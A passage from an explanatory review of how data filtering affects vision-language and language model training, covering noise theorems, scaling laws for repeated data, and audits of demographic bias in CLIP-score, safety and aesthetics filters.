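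Pareek and colleagues checked these rates on ten million simulated pairs with *r* = 4, varying η from 1 down to 0.001. The errors followed both predicted patterns until η became too small for the theorem's condition on *n*. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment with trained filtering models on real image-text pairs. As the share of clean pairs decreased in that experiment, accuracy fell more slowly with filtering than without it.

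### What the theorem assumes about content

In this model, whether a pair is mismatched does not depend on its content. A picture of a mango is as likely to have a wrong caption as a picture of a dog. The teacher is also, on average, equally accurate in every direction of the content space, because the content and the noise have the same distribution in all directions. The filter is more likely to keep pairs with a strong signal, whatever their content, so it reduces diversity only by reducing the number of pairs.

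Web data differ on both points. Some kinds of site use file names and search keywords as captions more often than others, and a teacher trained mostly on English recognises a smaller share of the good captions in Swahili than in English. The theorem does not cover a teacher whose accuracy varies across the data, but its rates can be used to reason about one.

In a hypothetical pool of 900,000 English pairs and 100,000 Swahili pairs, a tenth of the pairs in each language are matched. The teacher removes every mismatched pair and keeps 90% of the matched English pairs but only 30% of the matched Swahili ones. We treat each language as a separate learning problem.

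| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the pool | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Matched pairs | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Matched pairs kept | 81,000 | 3,000 |
| Error without filtering | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Error with filtering | 0.0035 | 0.018 |

Swahili's share of the matched pairs falls from 10% to 3.6%, and the ratio of Swahili error to English error rises from three to five. Swahili error itself still falls, because the benefit of removing the mismatched captions outweighs the loss of 7,000 good ones.

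If half of the Swahili captions are matched before filtering, however, the same teacher does harm, raising the error from 0.0063 to 0.0082. Under these assumptions, a filter harms a group when the share of the group's matched pairs that survive is smaller than the share of its pairs that were matched before filtering. The groups most at risk have accurate captions that the teacher cannot recognise. Real models transfer knowledge between languages, which would reduce the effect. Pareek and colleagues warn that filtering can worsen biases by selecting some subpopulations more than others.

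### How repeated pairs lose value

The theorem describes the best encoders that a dataset allows, however long they take to train. In practice, developers decide in advance how many samples a model will see, so with a stricter filter the model sees the remaining pairs more often.

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how much this repetition hurts performance in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*. They trained CLIP ViT-B/32 models on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and on the tenth of it that passes LAION's CLIP-score threshold of 0.28, then averaged the results on 18 of DataComp's 38 tasks. At 128 million samples seen, the filtered data led by 7.5 percentage points. The lead shrank as training continued, and beyond 450 million samples the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, while the model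 trained on the full pool had seen each pair three or four times.

To predict such reversals, Goyal and colleagues started from a common scaling law,

$$y=a\,n^{b}+c$$

where *y* is the model's error, *n* is now the number of samples seen, *a* is a constant, and *c* is the error that remains however long training lasts. The exponent *b* is negative and describes how useful the data are. With *b* = −0.18, doubling the samples seen removes about 12% of the error above *c*. With *b* = −0.10, it removes about 7%.

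They then assumed that the exponent shrinks each time the model goes through the same data. In the *k*-th pass it is

$$b_k=b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(k-1)/\tau}$$

where τ is a half-life: after τ repetitions, the data are half as useful as at first. Multiplying the effects of successive passes gives the error after *k* of them:

$$y_k=c+a\,N^{b}\cdot 2^{\,b_2}\cdot\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\right)^{b_3}\cdots\left(\tfrac{k}{k-1}\right)^{b_k}$$

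Here *N* is the number of pairs in the dataset. Each fraction is the factor by which a pass increases the total number of samples seen. For example, the third pass raises the total from 2*N* to 3*N*.

To fit the law, Goyal and colleagues ranked the pool by T-MARS score, a CLIP score computed after masking any text in the image. They divided the top 40% into four subsets of about 12.8 million pairs each, trained on each subset for 2 to 10 passes, and recorded zero-shot error on ImageNet.

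| Subset by T-MARS score | Exponent *b* | Half-life τ (passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | −0.18 | 4.36 |
| 10–20% | −0.15 | 4.27 |
| 20–30% | −0.12 | 3.00 |
| 30–40% | −0.10 | 1.55 |

The best subset loses about 15% of its value with each pass. By the fifth pass its exponent has shrunk to −0.095, so new pairs from the worst of the four subsets would be slightly more useful than another pass over the best subset.

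### Why the best threshold depends on the training budget

To predict how a combination of subsets will perform, such as the top 30% as a whole, Goyal and colleagues average the subsets' exponents and multiply each half-life by the number of subsets combined. The half-life grows because CLIP compares every image with the texts of other pairs. A pool three times as large contains nine times as many possible comparisons, so the model needs more passes to exhaust them.

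The fitted numbers let us compare the small, clean top 10% with the larger, noisier top 30%. The table gives the exponent's absolute value during the pass the model is completing at each point.

| Samples seen | Top 10%: pass | Top 10%: exponent | Top 30%: pass | Top 30%: exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 1 | 0.180 | 1 | 0.150 |
| 25.6 million | 2 | 0.154 | 1 | 0.150 |
| 38.4 million | 3 | 0.131 | 1 | 0.150 |
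| 76.8 million | 6 | 0.081 | 2 | 0.141 |
| 128 million | 10 | 0.043 | 4 | 0.125 |

From the third pass onwards, the model trained on the larger set learns faster, but it takes longer to overtake the model trained on the cleaner set in total accuracy, because that model has an early lead. According to the fitted curves for ImageNet, the top 10% is the best choice up to about 100 million samples seen, the top 20% between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Training runs at 32 million and 640 million samples agreed with this ordering. Filtering by plain CLIP score gave a similar pattern. Keeping the top 10–20% worked best with the smallest budget, and the order of the thresholds reversed with the largest.

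Goyal and colleagues predicted these curves without training on any of the combinations to fit them. The law also fitted existing CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs, with up to 34 billion samples seen. But they used a single batch size for their own runs, and they do not know whether the exponents and half-lives of a quality level stay the same in a pool 100 times larger. They note that with ten times as many pairs, the full pool might overtake the filtered data only after many more than 40 passes. The reversal at 450 million samples is therefore specific to this pool, but the general pattern that longer training favours looser filters is better supported.

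### Repetition and filtering in language models

Research on text shows the same pattern, although text models tolerate a few repetitions better. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text each time, but the value of further training eventually fell to zero. In the image-text fits, the second pass is already less useful than the first. *InfoLaw* (2026) introduces a scaling law for mixtures of text that vary in quality and repetition, and reports that conventional scaling laws work well as long as no data are repeated.

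*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that when high-quality text is scarce, using a looser filter is better than repeating the same text excessively. Experiments in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) indicate that repeating strictly filtered text can still work better when compute is limited.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a model with unlimited compute needs filtered data at all. They trained language models on about 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the text. Models with at least 330 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) eventually made better predictions when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the filtered versions. A model with 15 million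 parameters did best with filtered text, however long it trained.

One of the five filters kept only documents that a language detector classified as English, which made up 28.2% of the text. The test documents were in English, yet the larger models predicted them better after training on all the text than after training on the English subset. This suggests that data in other languages can help even on an English test, though the detector may also have rejected some useful English documents.

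Mohri and colleagues offer a simple theory of why size matters. Suppose the data mix *k* tasks with inputs that do not overlap, and the model has room for only *m* of them. Its lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j=m+1}^{k}\sigma_j^2+\text{noise}$$

where σ₁² is the contribution of the largest task, σ₂² that of the next, and so on. A task contributes more if it is more frequent. A model with enough room learns everything, including the junk, and loses nothing by it. A smaller model has to leave out the tasks that contribute least.

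This has a consequence for diversity that Mohri and colleagues do not draw. A dataset might contain three unrelated and equally difficult tasks: captions about dogs (50% of the data), keyword spam (30%) and captions about mangoes (20%). A model with room for two tasks learns dogs and spam, but if a filter removes the spam, it learns dogs and mangoes. A model with room for three learns about mangoes with or without the filter. A good filter can therefore help a small model learn rare content. For a large model, the same filter may bring no benefit and still risk removing rare content by mistake.

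Unfiltered training is not yet practical for the largest text datasets. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their source would beat training on the output of one standard filter only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs in the 2025 estimate they cite. They also expect wrong information to do lasting harm if there is enough of it, since a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it.

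Random caption mismatches cancel out, as in the theorem by Pareek and colleagues, but more data reinforces consistent errors. If sellers regularly label hurdy-gurdies as violins to attract searches, for example, adding more of their captions will make the model more confident in the wrong label.

### Easy examples or hard ones

A filter's effect also depends on which correct examples it keeps. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) studies this with a linear binary classifier. The training labels come from an imperfect source, whose boundary between the classes lies at an angle to the true one. If the cosine of that angle is ρ, the source mislabels a fraction (1/π) arccos ρ of the inputs, or 14% when ρ = 0.9. The filter has its own boundary and treats inputs far from it as easy and inputs near it as hard.

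Dohmatob and colleagues proved that, with abundant data, an accurate filter and a fixed share of examples to keep, which examples are best to keep depends on how accurate the labels are. Keeping the hard examples gives the lowest error if the labels are accurate, while keeping the easy ones does if the labels are poor. The second result makes sense because the wrong labels lie between the true boundary and the one used to label the data, and easy examples mostly lie outside that region.

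In simulations comparing keeping hard examples with keeping a random selection, using all the data was best when data were scarce or labels were poor. Removing most of the data helped only when data were plentiful and labels accurate. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) describes an earlier theory, from 2022, with a similar result. In that theory, it is best to keep only the hardest examples when there are many relative to the number of input dimensions, and to keep as many as possible when there are few.

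An experiment on ImageNet was consistent with the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues used a trained model to label images and select them for training. Easy examples made better training data than hard ones when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, but hard examples were better when it had been trained on 1.2 million.

These simulations seem to conflict with the result of Pareek and colleagues, in which filtering helps most when the data are worst. But the simulated filter uses only the input to select examples, so it can't directly remove wrong labels. Dohmatob and colleagues also derive the error for a filter that rejects examples whose labels differ from the ones it would assign. This is closer to CLIP filtering, which scores how well each image matches its text.

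A CLIP-score threshold mostly keeps pairs that the teacher already matches well, so it resembles keeping easy examples. The theory supports this for noisy data if the filter is accurate. It does not cover examples that look hard only because similar ones were rare in the teacher's training data. All its training inputs come from one distribution without rare groups, and in the main results the test inputs come from the same distribution.

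### Diversity in the theorems and fitted curves

The theorem by Pareek and colleagues shows that better-matched pairs alone can produce a gain, because the filter in their model lowers the error without changing the mix of content. The theorem does not show how much of the 9.1-point gain that Gadre and colleagues measured on ImageNet comes from better matching.

The scaling laws suggest that accuracy and diversity conflict less with longer training. Moving from the top 10% to the top 30% of a pool only adds pairs, so no language or region loses any. Gadre and colleagues found that a stricter CLIP-score threshold raised the share of English captions, so a looser one should lower it. A developer with a large budget may therefore choose a more varied dataset purely to improve ImageNet accuracy, although even the top 30% leaves out most of the pool.

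Goyal and colleagues interpret the half-life τ as a measure of a subset's diversity, since varied data should stay useful for longer. By this measure, the lowest-scoring subset is the least diverse. Yet low-scoring pairs probably include more languages, given what Gadre and colleagues found. The fits use ImageNet error, so τ measures how quickly repeated data stop improving ImageNet accuracy. A subset full of Swahili captions and pictures of local food could have a short half-life simply because it does little to help a model recognise ImageNet's classes. The average over 18 tasks does not solve this, because those tasks include no geographical test sets such as Dollar Street or GeoDE.

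Other scaling laws also don't account for which people and places a dataset covers. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds data quality to the equation as a single number, which can be the same for two datasets with very different coverage.

Repetition also affects small groups in a way that average error hides. Suppose a group supplies 1.28 million pairs, 1% of a pool of 128 million, and a filter keeps 10% of the pool but only 2% of the group, or 25,600 pairs. Over 640 million samples, a model trained on the filtered data sees each of these pairs 50 times, while a model trained on the whole pool sees all 1.28 million of the group's pairs five times each. Training longer on the filtered data repeats the 25,600 pairs without restoring any of the others.

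## Audits of what filters remove

The last example used an invented group that loses 98% of its pairs to a filter. To find real pass rates, researchers audit filters. They apply a filter to a raw pool, sort the pairs into groups, and compare how much of each group survives. Because an audit doesn't involve training a model, it can show what a filter removes but not whether the removal makes a model worse.

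### How the CommonPool audit worked

Hong and colleagues published what they believe is the first large study of bias in image-text filtering. They took 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool and, as DataComp does, kept the 30% with the highest CLIP ViT-L/14 scores (3.84 million pairs). CommonPool's safety filters had already run, so the study's pass rates measure only the effect of the CLIP score.

The pool does not record who appears in an image or where a page comes from, so Hong and colleagues inferred both from the caption, the image and the web address.

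| Label | How they inferred it | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Language-detection software | 100,000 captions |
| Gender and age | Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service | About 11,000 images with one face |
| Gender and race | Most similar faces in a database of 597 people who had stated their gender and race | The same images (5,514 with a confident gender label) |
| Country | Ending of the web address | 12.8 million pairs |
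| Country | Location of the website's server | 770,000 pairs |
| Type of website | Categories from Cloudflare, an internet company | About 400,000 pairs |

They also searched the captions for words about gender, sexual orientation, ethnicity and religion, such as "women", "lesbian", "Latino" and "Muslim". They left out "black" and "white" after finding that these words mostly described clothes.

### The arithmetic of exclusion amplification

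English captions made up 35.5% of the sample and had a pass rate of 48%, the highest of any common language. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese were among the next highest. A group's share of the filtered data follows from its pass rate:

$$\text{share after}=\text{share before}\times\frac{\text{pass rate of the group}}{\text{pass rate of the whole pool}}$$

For English, this gives 35.5% × 0.48 / 0.30, so filtering raises the English share from 35.5% to about 57%. Of every 1,000 pairs in the pool, 355 have English captions, and 170 of those pass the filter. Only about 130 of the other 645 pass, a rate of 20%.

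Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases where already scarce groups have lower pass rates than common ones. Among languages with at least 100 captions in the sample, the rarer ones tended to have lower pass rates, and the trend was statistically significant.

A small gap between male and female pass rates can produce a large change in the measured gender imbalance. Rekognition labelled 42.1% more faces male than female in the raw pool, and 63.9% more after filtering. The ratio of male to female faces therefore rose from 1.421 to 1.639, so the male pass rate must be 1.639 / 1.421 = 1.153 times the female one. Hong and colleagues report that the two rates differ by 3.8 percentage points, which puts the female rate at about 3.8 / 0.153 = 24.8% and the male rate at about 28.6%.

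| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Male surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering (approximate) | 4,540 | 6,460 | 42% |
| Pass rate | 24.8% | 28.6% | |
| After filtering (approximate) | 1,130 | 1,850 | 64% |

The male surplus grew by 22 percentage points, but the female share of faces fell only from 41% to 38%. The second method of labelling faces gave a smaller gap in pass rates, 24.9% for female faces and 27.6% for male faces, and the male surplus grew from 26% to 39%.

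The direction of the gap depends on age. Among children and teenagers, faces labelled female were more common than those labelled male and more likely to pass the filter. Above the age of 20, both patterns reversed.

Race fits the pattern less well. Hong and colleagues' method labelled 66.8% of the faces White, but these passed the filter less often than the much rarer faces labelled Latino or Black. Only faces labelled Asian passed less often. The race labels are also less reliable. In a test on people whose race was known, the method was right 90.6% of the time overall but only 65% of the time for Latina women.

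### Identity words, countries and websites

Captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" had much lower pass rates than captions with other identity words. An earlier study found the same pattern in a text filter that used a list of banned words, but CLIP has no such list and was not trained to detect offensive text. Differences in language are unlikely to explain the gap, because the search terms are English and most captions in both groups presumably are too.

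The caption results for women are quite different from the face results. Captions containing "woman" or "women" had a pass rate of 61%, about twice the pool's average and well above the average for English. A caption that mentions a woman probably describes what is in the picture, which raises its CLIP score, whereas a photograph of a woman can have any caption. Whether a filter favours or disfavours a group can therefore depend on the measure used.

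The words "technology", "career" and "person" had higher pass rates in captions that also mentioned men, as did "queen", "girl" and "valentines" in captions that also mentioned women. Hong and colleagues conclude that the filter favours stereotypes. But they selected the 20 words with the widest gap in each direction, so some of these gaps could be due to chance. Captions about well-paid or prestigious jobs had slightly lower pass rates, the opposite of what an earlier study of text filters had found.

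Websites with Western country-code domains had most of the highest pass rates, and those with non-Western ones had most of the lowest. Server locations showed a similar pattern, and British and American news sites had much higher pass rates than news sites elsewhere. When Hong and colleagues repeated these three comparisons using only English captions, the gaps shrank. Some non-Western countries then had high pass rates, but many still had low ones. Language therefore explains much, but not all, of the geographical bias.

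Among types of website, stock photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next. These sites sell images that customers find by searching, so they have a strong reason to describe each one accurately. Differences in alt-text quality between sites could also explain some of the other gaps. If pages about one group more often come from sites with careful alt-text, that group will have a higher pass rate even with an unbiased filter. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but say they could not check it across the pool.

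Errors in the inferred labels are another limitation. Random errors would hide a gap between two groups by making them look more alike than they are. Errors that are more common for some groups could create a false gap, and face-analysis software is known to make such errors. The software also assigns everyone to one of two genders. The second method groups faces using CLIP's own image vectors, so its groups may differ from how people describe themselves.

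### CLIP scores and household income

Differences in alt-text are less of a problem if every image of the same thing is given the same text. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, did this with Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs labelled with monthly income. They paired each image with a sentence such as "This is a photo of a toilet", calculated the CLIP score, and then divided the images into four income groups of about equal size.

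| Monthly income (US dollars) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| 195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| 694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| 2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

All three models gave the lowest scores to the poorest households. The gap persisted in ViT-G/14, which is larger and was trained on different data (LAION). With ViT-B/32, income and score had a moderate rank correlation of 0.35. Scores stopped rising with income among the richer half of households.

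Small differences in average score can matter a lot when a model ranks images. For each household item, Nwatu and colleagues ranked all the photographs by score and selected the top N, where N was the number of photographs of that item. They then counted how many of the item's photographs were among those selected. For toilet paper, CLIP found 86.5% of the images from the richest group and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Across all items, it missed 86.5% of the images from the poorest group.

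But some of the low scores are arguably correct. Dollar Street applies the label "toilet paper" to whatever a household uses as toilet paper, including leaves, grass and newspaper. A photograph of a newspaper is a poor match for the words "toilet paper", and a web page with that photograph might well call it a newspaper. The sentences in this experiment are also much more uniform than real alt-text. The results therefore show that images from poor homes get lower CLIP scores when the label stays the same, but they do not measure how often such images in a web dataset would pass the filter.

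### Are the rejected captions bad?

Dataset builders can reasonably reply to these audits that a mismatched caption is a poor training example no matter who it is about. If bad captions are more common for some groups, equal pass rates would mean keeping bad pairs from those groups or discarding good pairs from others. The filter also improves the trained model on standard tests. In DataComp's largest experiments, Gadre and colleagues found that keeping the top 30% of pairs raised average accuracy over the 38 tasks from 62.1% to 65.0%.

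The strength of the reply depends on how reliably a low score indicates a bad caption. English captions may pass more often because more of them match their images, or because CLIP scores English captions more accurately. The audit can't separate these explanations because nobody checked by hand whether the rejected captions were accurate.

CLIP's English training probably explains a large part of the gap between languages. The geographical gaps are smaller among English captions, which supports this explanation. The gap is harder to explain for captions about LGBTQ+ people. CLIP may associate LGBTQ+ terms with too few kinds of image, or the captions may more often be headlines that do not describe the picture. Reading a random sample of rejected captions from each group and counting the accurate ones would help settle the question.

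The answer affects whether a developer should use separate thresholds for English and other languages. Suppose the developer keeps the top 30% of pairs in each group. Out of 1,000 pairs, the filter would keep about 107 English pairs instead of 170, and 194 pairs in other languages instead of 130, so lower-scoring pairs in other languages would replace roughly 64 English ones. This would help if CLIP had given accurate captions low scores because it could not process their language, but would do harm if the captions were mismatched.

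*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* also proposes filtering different groups to different degrees. Its method has a model select data for its own further training and mixes other data back in so that training does not only reinforce what the model has already learned.

A multilingual filtering model would address the problem more directly. Schuhmann and colleagues used a multilingual CLIP to filter the multilingual part of LAION-5B, so the CommonPool pass rates do not apply to it. Hong and colleagues argue that their results cast doubt on this data, but their argument relies on an English-trained CLIP having filtered it. The multilingual model may also have favoured some languages, but a separate audit would be needed to check.

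### What safety filters miss and what they wrongly remove

Hong and colleagues also checked how well CommonPool's safety filters had worked. About 1% of the pairs in their website sample, 4,104 out of roughly 400,000, came from sites that Cloudflare classed as pornographic, violent or extremist. The CLIP-score filter kept 1,038 of these pairs. They also read the captions from these sites and found 211 with sexually explicit text, 11 of which the CLIP-score filter kept.

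In the full CommonPool, these proportions correspond to about 130 million pairs from such sites and 6 to 7 million with sexually explicit captions. The count of explicit captions is probably too low, because the researchers looked only at English text on sites that Cloudflare had flagged. They estimate that 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions would pass the CLIP-score filter, but this estimate is based on 11 examples. They chose not to view the images.

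Filters that check only images or only text can miss harmful content in the other. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) examined the English part of LAION-5B, where LAION had given each image a score for explicit content. Some images below the recommended cut-off still had captions containing hateful or aggressive language. An image classifier cannot detect language in captions, so the paper recommends filtering both images and text.

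CommonPool's download software blurs faces by default, but Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that it misses at least 100 million images of real faces. They also found credit card and passport numbers in the data.

A stricter filter would miss fewer harmful images, but it would also remove more harmless ones, and some groups would lose more images than others. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three image classifiers on photographs that they treated as safe. The classifier that LAION supplied with LAION-5B wrongly flagged one of 11,685 images without people, but 7.5% of images with people from Conceptual Captions.

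All three classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men. With LAION's classifier, the gap on Conceptual Captions reached 17.9 percentage points. Most of the wrongly flagged women were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. Many of the flagged men had features associated with femininity. The classifiers also made more errors on younger people and people with lighter skin. CommonPool used a different classifier, but Gadre and colleagues trained it on the same data LAION had used, so it may have similar faults.

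Some developers accept such errors to catch more harmful material. *MONET* (2026), which presents an open dataset for training image generators, describes a rule that removes an image if any of three detectors flags it. This lets fewer harmful images through, but it also removes every image that any detector flags by mistake. If the detectors all tend to flag harmless pictures of women, the rule will remove more of them than any one detector would.

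### Who and what the LAION-Aesthetics score favours

Developers of image generators often want attractive pictures as well as accurate captions. Many use the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. It uses only the image, so developers cannot justify its exclusions by arguing that mismatched captions make poor training data. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected with the tool.

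In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor on three collections. The first was the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset, about 1.2 billion images from LAION-5B with English captions and scores of at least 4.5. The others were 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. Taylor and colleagues focused on scores of 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality. About one in 2,000 images in the LAION-Aesthetics Dataset scores that high.

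In that dataset, the captions of high-scoring images mentioned some identity groups more often than chance would predict and others less often. Words for women were the most over-represented, with 15,706 captions containing "woman" or "women". Words for men and for LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Only 102 captions contained "gay", 20 "lesbian" and 9 "transgender". The captions also over-represented Hindus, Buddhists and Christians and under-represented Jews and Muslims.

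Captions about Asian or African people scored higher than those about European people. Taylor and colleagues caution that captions often mention race only when the person is not white, so this comparison may be weak evidence about white people in the images. They also found that the high-scoring images came disproportionately from sites where independent artists and photographers show their work. The over-representation of women could partly reflect what these photographers choose to shoot.

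In the museum's collection, only 177 images scored 6.5 or more. Of these, 72 were oil paintings and 60 were Japanese woodblock prints. None came from the departments of Egyptian art, Islamic art, or African, Oceanian and ancient American art. A lower cut-off of 6 includes more images, which makes it easier to compare departments.

| Museum department | Images | Median score | Share scoring 6 or more |
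|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor's ratings reflect Western taste, but the table only partly supports this. European sculpture did no better than Islamic art, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of any department. The predictor seems to rate flat, realistic pictures above photographs of objects. This still disadvantages cultures whose art in the museum consists mostly of objects, but the cause may be the type of art more than its origin. Comparing paintings only with paintings from other cultures would test this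 better.

WikiArt provides clearer evidence of a preference for realism, because it consists mainly of paintings by Western artists. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the images but 73% of those scoring 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached that score. Edouard Cortès, who painted views of Paris, had 208 of 214 works at or above the cut-off, compared with one of 762 for Picasso and none of 479 for Dalí.

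To find out where these preferences came from, Taylor and colleagues traced the predictor's history through public code, documentation and a video on LAION's chat server. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone. It is a small network that calculates a score from an image's CLIP vector. He trained it on ratings from three sources.

| Source of ratings | Images | Average ratings per image | Who rated them |
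|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 AI-generated images | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from LAION-5B | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

In the second source, the 50 most active people gave 87.4% of the ratings, and its documentation warns that the raters were mostly Western. Schuhmann also combined scores that mean different things. Members of the contest site judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, while the other raters said how much they liked an image. In the video, he explains that he chose the network by looking at its results and weighted the three sources according to his own taste. He also invited others to improve the tool, but LAION had not released a replacement by January 2026.

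About 60% of the training images were photographs, which could explain the preference for realism. But Taylor and colleagues did not retrain the predictor with different images or raters, so they can't say how much the images and the raters each contributed. Some of the bias may also come from the CLIP vectors, in which case new ratings alone would not remove it.

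## Training experiments on standard benchmarks and shifted images

Researchers measure a filter's effect on the trained model by training the same model on differently filtered versions of one data pool and comparing the results. Most of these experiments test the models on ImageNet and its shifted versions.

### Filters compared on the same pool

DataComp uses this design at four scales, each with its own fixed model and training code. Gadre and colleagues provide pools of 12.8 million, 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs, and the number of samples seen during training equals the size of the pool. One training run takes 4 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip at the smallest scale and 81 hours on 512 of them at the largest.

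With the 128-million-pair pool, every type of filter in Gadre and colleagues' main results raised both ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on its six shifted versions. The filter that combines image clusters with the CLIP score produced the most accurate model on both measures. It kept 14.0 million pairs and raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 29.7% and average shifted accuracy from 15.2% to 23.9%. At the largest scale, the same filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2% and average shifted accuracy from 61.2% to 67.9%.

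The ranking of filters was similar across scales, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.90, so small experiments are a reasonable guide to large ones. But a strict filter can leave too little data when the pool is small. From 12.8 million pairs, the combined filter kept 1.4 million, and the model trained on them reached 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 5.1% for the CLIP-score filter alone.

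Some filters also raised ImageNet accuracy but lowered scores on other tasks. In the 1.28-billion-pair pool, keeping only English captions that contain the name of an ImageNet class raised ImageNet accuracy from 45.9% to 56.1%, but the average score on the retrieval tasks fell from 41.9% to 35.2%. Captions that name one of these classes may not cover enough of the ways people describe pictures. But the same filter did not lower retrieval scores in the two smaller pools, so the loss may depend on scale.

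### Whether the filtered models are more robust

These gains on shifted images may be no larger than we would expect from the gains on ImageNet, in which case effective robustness has not risen. Gadre and colleagues report that models trained on their pool are more robust than models trained on ImageNet. To find out whether filtering adds to this advantage, we have to compare filtered models with unfiltered ones that are equally accurate on ImageNet.

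DataComp's different scales allow a rough comparison of filtered and unfiltered models at the same ImageNet accuracy. The unfiltered models reached 17.6% on ImageNet and 15.2% on the shifted tests with 128 million pairs, and 45.9% and 37.8% with 1.28 billion. A straight line between these two points on the logit scale estimates an unfiltered model's shifted accuracy at any ImageNet accuracy in between. The model trained with the combined filter reached 29.7% on ImageNet, for which the line predicts 24.7% on the shifted tests. It scored 23.9%, which is 0.8 percentage points lower. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the 1.28-billion-pair pool, using the unfiltered models at that scale and the next.

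| Filter | Pairs kept (millions) | ImageNet | Shifted tests | Difference from unfiltered trend | Difference in the larger pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 17.6% | 15.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Basic rules | 30 | 22.6% | 19.3% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| LAION-2B rules | 13 | 23.0% | 19.8% | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Captions naming ImageNet classes | 31 | 25.5% | 21.5% | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Image clusters near ImageNet | 29 | 26.8% | 21.3% | −1.1 | −1.8 |
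| CLIP score, top 30% | 38 | 27.3% | 23.0% | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Image clusters and CLIP score | 14 | 29.7% | 23.9% | −0.8 | −1.6 |

By this estimate, filtering raised accuracy without raising effective robustness. Most filters improved accuracy on shifted images about as much as training on a larger unfiltered pool would have. The two filters that select images similar to ImageNet's fell slightly below the trend at both scales. The estimates are rough because each trend line is drawn through two points and the larger pools were used to train larger models. The shortfall of one or two points is also small compared with the gain of nearly nine points in accuracy on shifted images, so a developer who wanted a model to recognise sketches would still do better with the combined filter than with no filter.

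### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

Earlier experiments help explain why most filters change effective robustness so little. In 2022, Fang and colleagues tested five possible reasons why CLIP is more robust than ordinary ImageNet models: the number of training images, the kinds of images, learning from captions, using sentences as class names during testing, and the training objective.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" isolates the effect of captions by using images that have both captions and class labels. The study traced 463,622 of ImageNet's training images back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags to use as captions. It then trained CLIP models on the captions and ordinary classifiers with the same image encoder on the labels. The CLIP models were about as robust as standard ImageNet models,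 so captions alone had not made them more robust.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues removed the language model. They trained an image encoder on 15 million Flickr images without text, then taught it ImageNet's classes using labels found by searching the captions for class names. Its accuracy was similar to that of CLIP trained on the same images and captions. They concluded that the mix of training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Captions matter indirectly, because they let developers train on varied images that nobody has labelled.

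Fang and colleagues also ran a small test of filtering on the Flickr captions. When they kept only the images whose text passed a filter for English, 79% of the pairs remained and ImageNet accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5%. When they used only titles as text, 43% remained and accuracy fell from 26.2% to 15.7%. Cleaner captions did not make up for the lost images in this dataset, which was small and already carefully selected.

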